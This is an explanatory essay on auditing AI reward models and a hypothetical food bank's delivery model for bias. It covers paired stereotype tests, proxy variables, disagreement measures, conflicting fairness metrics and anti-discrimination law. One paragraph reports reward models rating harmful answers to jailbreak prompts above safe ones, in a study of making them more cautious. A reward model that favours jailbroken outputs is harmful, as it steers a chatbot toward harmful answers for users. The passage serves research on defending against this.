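In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) applied paired tests to 27 reward models and studied five closely. In one test, each model scored two ways of continuing a text, one stereotypical and one that contradicted the stereotype. A leading model scored the stereotype higher in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% about professions, but in 43% about race and 40% about religion. These opposite tendencies nearly cancelled out in the overall rate of 51%, which looks almost neutral.

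Two tests for the same bias can also give conflicting results. Another of the five models had almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about people at work, but it chose the gender stereotype 67% of the time in the first test. Across 24 models, those ranked higher on a standard reward-model benchmark avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but did no better on gender.

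A model can avoid stereotypes too strongly. One model preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, so using it to select a chatbot's answers could make them less relevant. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text reduced the figure to 13%. An auditor should therefore test the model with the prompt format that the finished system uses.

### Outcomes by group

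An auditor has to check the model's decisions on real cases to catch proxies. Suppose the food bank compares 100 majority sites and 100 minority sites with the same level of need (all figures are invented). The model sends deliveries to 60 of the majority sites and 36 of the minority sites, so the minority rate is 0.6 times the majority rate. The staff suspect that travel time causes the gap, so the auditor compares sites at similar distances.

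| Travel time | Majority sites | Majority sites served | Minority sites | Minority sites served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 75 | 54 (72%) | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| 15 minutes or more | 25 | 6 (24%) | 75 | 18 (24%) |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 36 (36%) |

The gap disappears at each distance, which shows that the model's use of travel time, or of something closely tied to it, produces the whole difference. The difference may still be unfair, because the matched figures would be equal even if residents' prejudice had doubled the weight on travel time. The auditor now knows to examine that weight, and the staff must justify it. If a gap had remained after matching, the auditor would have looked for a second proxy.

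Matching sites on need fails if staff estimate need from past deliveries, because the auditor will then compare neglected minority sites with majority sites that actually need less.

Careless matching can also make a test show a bias that doesn't exist. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points. But the Black and White names had appeared on different applications, and the effect fell to 0.01 points when the researchers compared the same applications.

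### Predicting the protected trait

The auditor can also train a separate model to predict each site's district from the inputs to the food bank's model. If the predictions are accurate, the inputs can together act as a proxy for district.

Plain accuracy is misleading here. Suppose a fifth of the city's sites serve minority districts and the pattern in the table holds across the city. Guessing "minority" whenever a trip takes 15 minutes or more would be right for 75% of sites. Guessing "majority" every time would be right for 80%, although it uses no information about the sites. A better measure is the average of the accuracy for each group, which is 75% for the travel-time rule and 50% for the constant guess.

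An auditor may be able to predict from the inputs to the food bank's model which districts are minority districts, but this doesn't prove discrimination, since the model may give the revealing inputs almost no weight. Some of those inputs may also be there for good reason. If minority districts are hungrier, a measure of hunger will help to identify them, and removing it would hurt the people the auditor wants to protect. If the prediction fails, that is only weak evidence that the inputs don't reveal group membership, because a better predictive model might succeed.

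A more direct test measures how far group membership predicts the scores. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) applied this test to reward models that judge images. Race, gender and the combination of the two significantly predicted the scores, and the pattern resembled real-world demographics more than differences in image quality. Developers who use such scores to choose training images would therefore also filter people by race and gender.

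### Re-running the model with other choices

The food bank's survey results favoured the shortest trips before weighting and the greatest need afterwards, so a single run is weak evidence of how firm a result is. The auditor should refit the model on many random resamples of the respondents, then with every sampling weight, pooling constant and combining rule that the staff could reasonably have chosen. It is best to resample each person's answers as a set, because drawing answers separately would make the results look too certain.

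It matters whose outcomes change between runs. Suppose 20 of the 200 sites in the table gain or lose their delivery depending on the combining rule, and 16 of them are minority sites. Then 10% of decisions are unstable overall, but 16% are unstable for minority sites and 4% for majority sites. *APPA* (2026) compares several rules for combining groups' rewards in language-model training. It warns that a plain average can hide poor results for one group, while training only on the worst-served group's reward discards useful information from the other groups' rewards.

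An auditor testing a reward model should also vary the language model it was built from, because that model influences the scores in a way that even a perfect panel of raters wouldn't reveal or remove. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. They then had the reward models score every possible one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and ranked words about relationships lower. This difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Training on about 100,000 comparisons from another dataset mostly removed it, but reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both.

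Small gaps can also grow after launch. The *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* slides describe a system that collects more data from the people who use it most and then serves them better, so they use it even more. In the slides' illustration, a 10% advantage becomes 40% after 15 rounds. This would happen if, for example, the ratio between the two groups' quality were raised to the power 1.088 each round. A power below 1 would shrink the gap. The slides recommend simulating at least ten rounds before launch and setting a limit that triggers a review, such as one group getting twice the quality of another.

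### Looking for hidden disagreement

The tests by group require the auditor to know which groups to compare. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues developed, can reveal disagreement without any group labels. Instead of a single score, each answer gets an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, which is large when people seem to value the answer very differently. In one version, the probability that a random person prefers answer A to answer B is:

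P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If 60% of people prefer A, the averages might be 0.25 apart with a combined spread of 1, or 1 apart with a combined spread of 4. A single pair isn't enough to tell which, so the software has to compare each answer with many others.

An overall measure, r², is the variance of the average scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average σ². A value of 1 means that people agree about every answer, and lower values mean more hidden disagreement. The researchers tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. It was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but fell to 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels, because the raters were applying different standards.

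They also used the spread to make a reward model more cautious, by judging each answer on the lowest percentile of its predicted scores. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases, compared with 13% for the more successful of the two cautious versions. That version was 2 points less accurate at judging helpfulness.

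That caution could hurt a minority. In the earlier example, if the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, 80% of students lose 1 unit and 20% gain 10. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so the 1st percentile of a normal distribution is 1.2 − 2.33 × 4.4, or about −9, although no student loses more than 1 unit. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, a large gain for a few students also raises the estimated risk of a large loss. A cautious chatbot would therefore leave the grant out.

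The method is therefore better for finding disputed answers than for choosing between them. It can't show who disagrees or why, and careless raters can widen the spread as much as a moral dispute does. It also can't detect the views of people who were never asked. If no low-income students rated the chatbot, its answers about the grant would look uncontroversial.

### Why fairness measures conflict

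Even a complete set of test results may not show whether the model is fair, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 minority sites and 30 of 100 majority sites are in serious need. The table compares three ways of choosing sites with imperfect information. In each cell, the minority figure comes first.

| What the staff equalise | Sites served | Needy sites that get a delivery | Deliveries that reach a needy site |
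|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 56 / 38 | 80% / 80% | 86% / 63% |
| Number of deliveries | 47 / 47 | 67% / 83% | 86% / 53% |
| Share of deliveries that reach need | 56 / 21 | 80% / 60% | 86% / 86% |

In the first row, the model finds 80% of the needy sites in each group and wrongly picks 20% of the rest. Minority sites therefore get 56 deliveries, 48 to needy sites and 8 to others, and majority sites get 38, 24 to needy sites and 14 to others. In the second row, the staff drop minority sites and add majority sites at random until the totals match. In the third row, they use a stricter cut-off for majority sites, which picks 18 needy sites and 3 others.

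The conflict follows from a formula. Let p be the proportion of a group's sites that are needy, t the proportion of needy sites the model finds, and e the proportion of other sites it wrongly picks:

share of deliveries that reach need = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × e)

If t and e are the same for both groups, the share still rises with p, so a delivery to the needier group is more likely to reach real need. The two measures can agree if p is the same for both groups or if the model never picks a site that isn't needy. A perfect model would satisfy both measures, but it would serve 60 minority sites and 30 majority ones, so it would fail a test of equal numbers.

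Treating similar cases alike can also conflict with giving groups equal results. In the earlier table of matched sites, the model treated equally distant sites the same, yet served 60% of majority sites and 36% of minority sites. This conflict arises only if the groups differ on the relevant attributes, so the Stanford slides overstate it when they call this kind of conflict an impossibility that constrains every system. The conflict also depends on what counts as similar, since the model doesn't treat similar sites alike if only need should matter.

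For the food bank, the proportion of needy sites that get a delivery is probably the best main measure, because people go hungry when a site is missed. A loan officer might care more about the share of approved borrowers who repay. Whoever chooses the main measure should do so before the audit and publish the other measures as well.

### Who sets the standard

The food bank could ask residents whether the results are fair, but their answers can't certify that the model is fair, because their choices shaped it. If prejudice influenced their choices between sites, it will probably influence their verdict too. Suppose the majority makes up 80% of the city and the minority 20%, and that 80% of the majority and 30% of the minority call the model fair. The citywide figure is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, which the managers could publish as public approval even though most of the minority disagrees.

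Self-interest affects these ratings even without prejudice. In an online experiment, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. This effect was larger than that of telling them the algorithm was very biased against some groups, and its strength depended partly on their education. The people who judged a kidney-placement model fair in the study by Telukunta and colleagues had no kidney at stake, so they had less reason to favour themselves.

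The managers can reduce the problem by asking residents to choose a fairness measure before anyone knows which group it favours, and by reporting each group's answers separately. Minority residents should also help decide what the audit looks for, since they are more likely to know about a locked gate or a bus that no longer runs. Someone still has to make the final decision on grounds other than popularity, and in some fields the law already settles part of it.

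### What the law requires

Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule that harms one protected group more than others can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine for employment in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An employer can defend the rule by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

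Under federal guidelines from 1978, regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The food bank's ratio of 0.6 is below that threshold. But with only 100 sites in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.82, so the true ratio could be slightly above it. The guidelines cover employment, so applying them to the food bank is only an analogy.

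The federal government has since scaled back its enforcement against disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, which can include food banks. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue their employers for disparate impact under Title VII. Intentional discrimination by federally funded organisations remains illegal.

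Some places require an audit by law. In New York City, employers who use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit every year and publish the ratios between groups' selection rates. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

American law also limits the repairs. The 1991 Act forbids employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests. A stricter cut-off for one group, like the one in the third row of the fairness table, would therefore be illegal in hiring, even if it was meant to equalize a measure of fairness.

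The European Union's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under its 2000 directive on racial equality, a neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive covers jobs, education, social protection, and goods and services offered to the public. It sets no numerical threshold. A food bank defending the weight it gives to travel time would have to explain why it needed that weight, which might be hard if opening a second depot would serve the same aim.

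The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. The Act lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose if other data won't do and they follow strict safeguards. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. A private charity's delivery formula would probably fall outside the high-risk list, but a model that decides who qualifies for a city's food benefits could well be on it.
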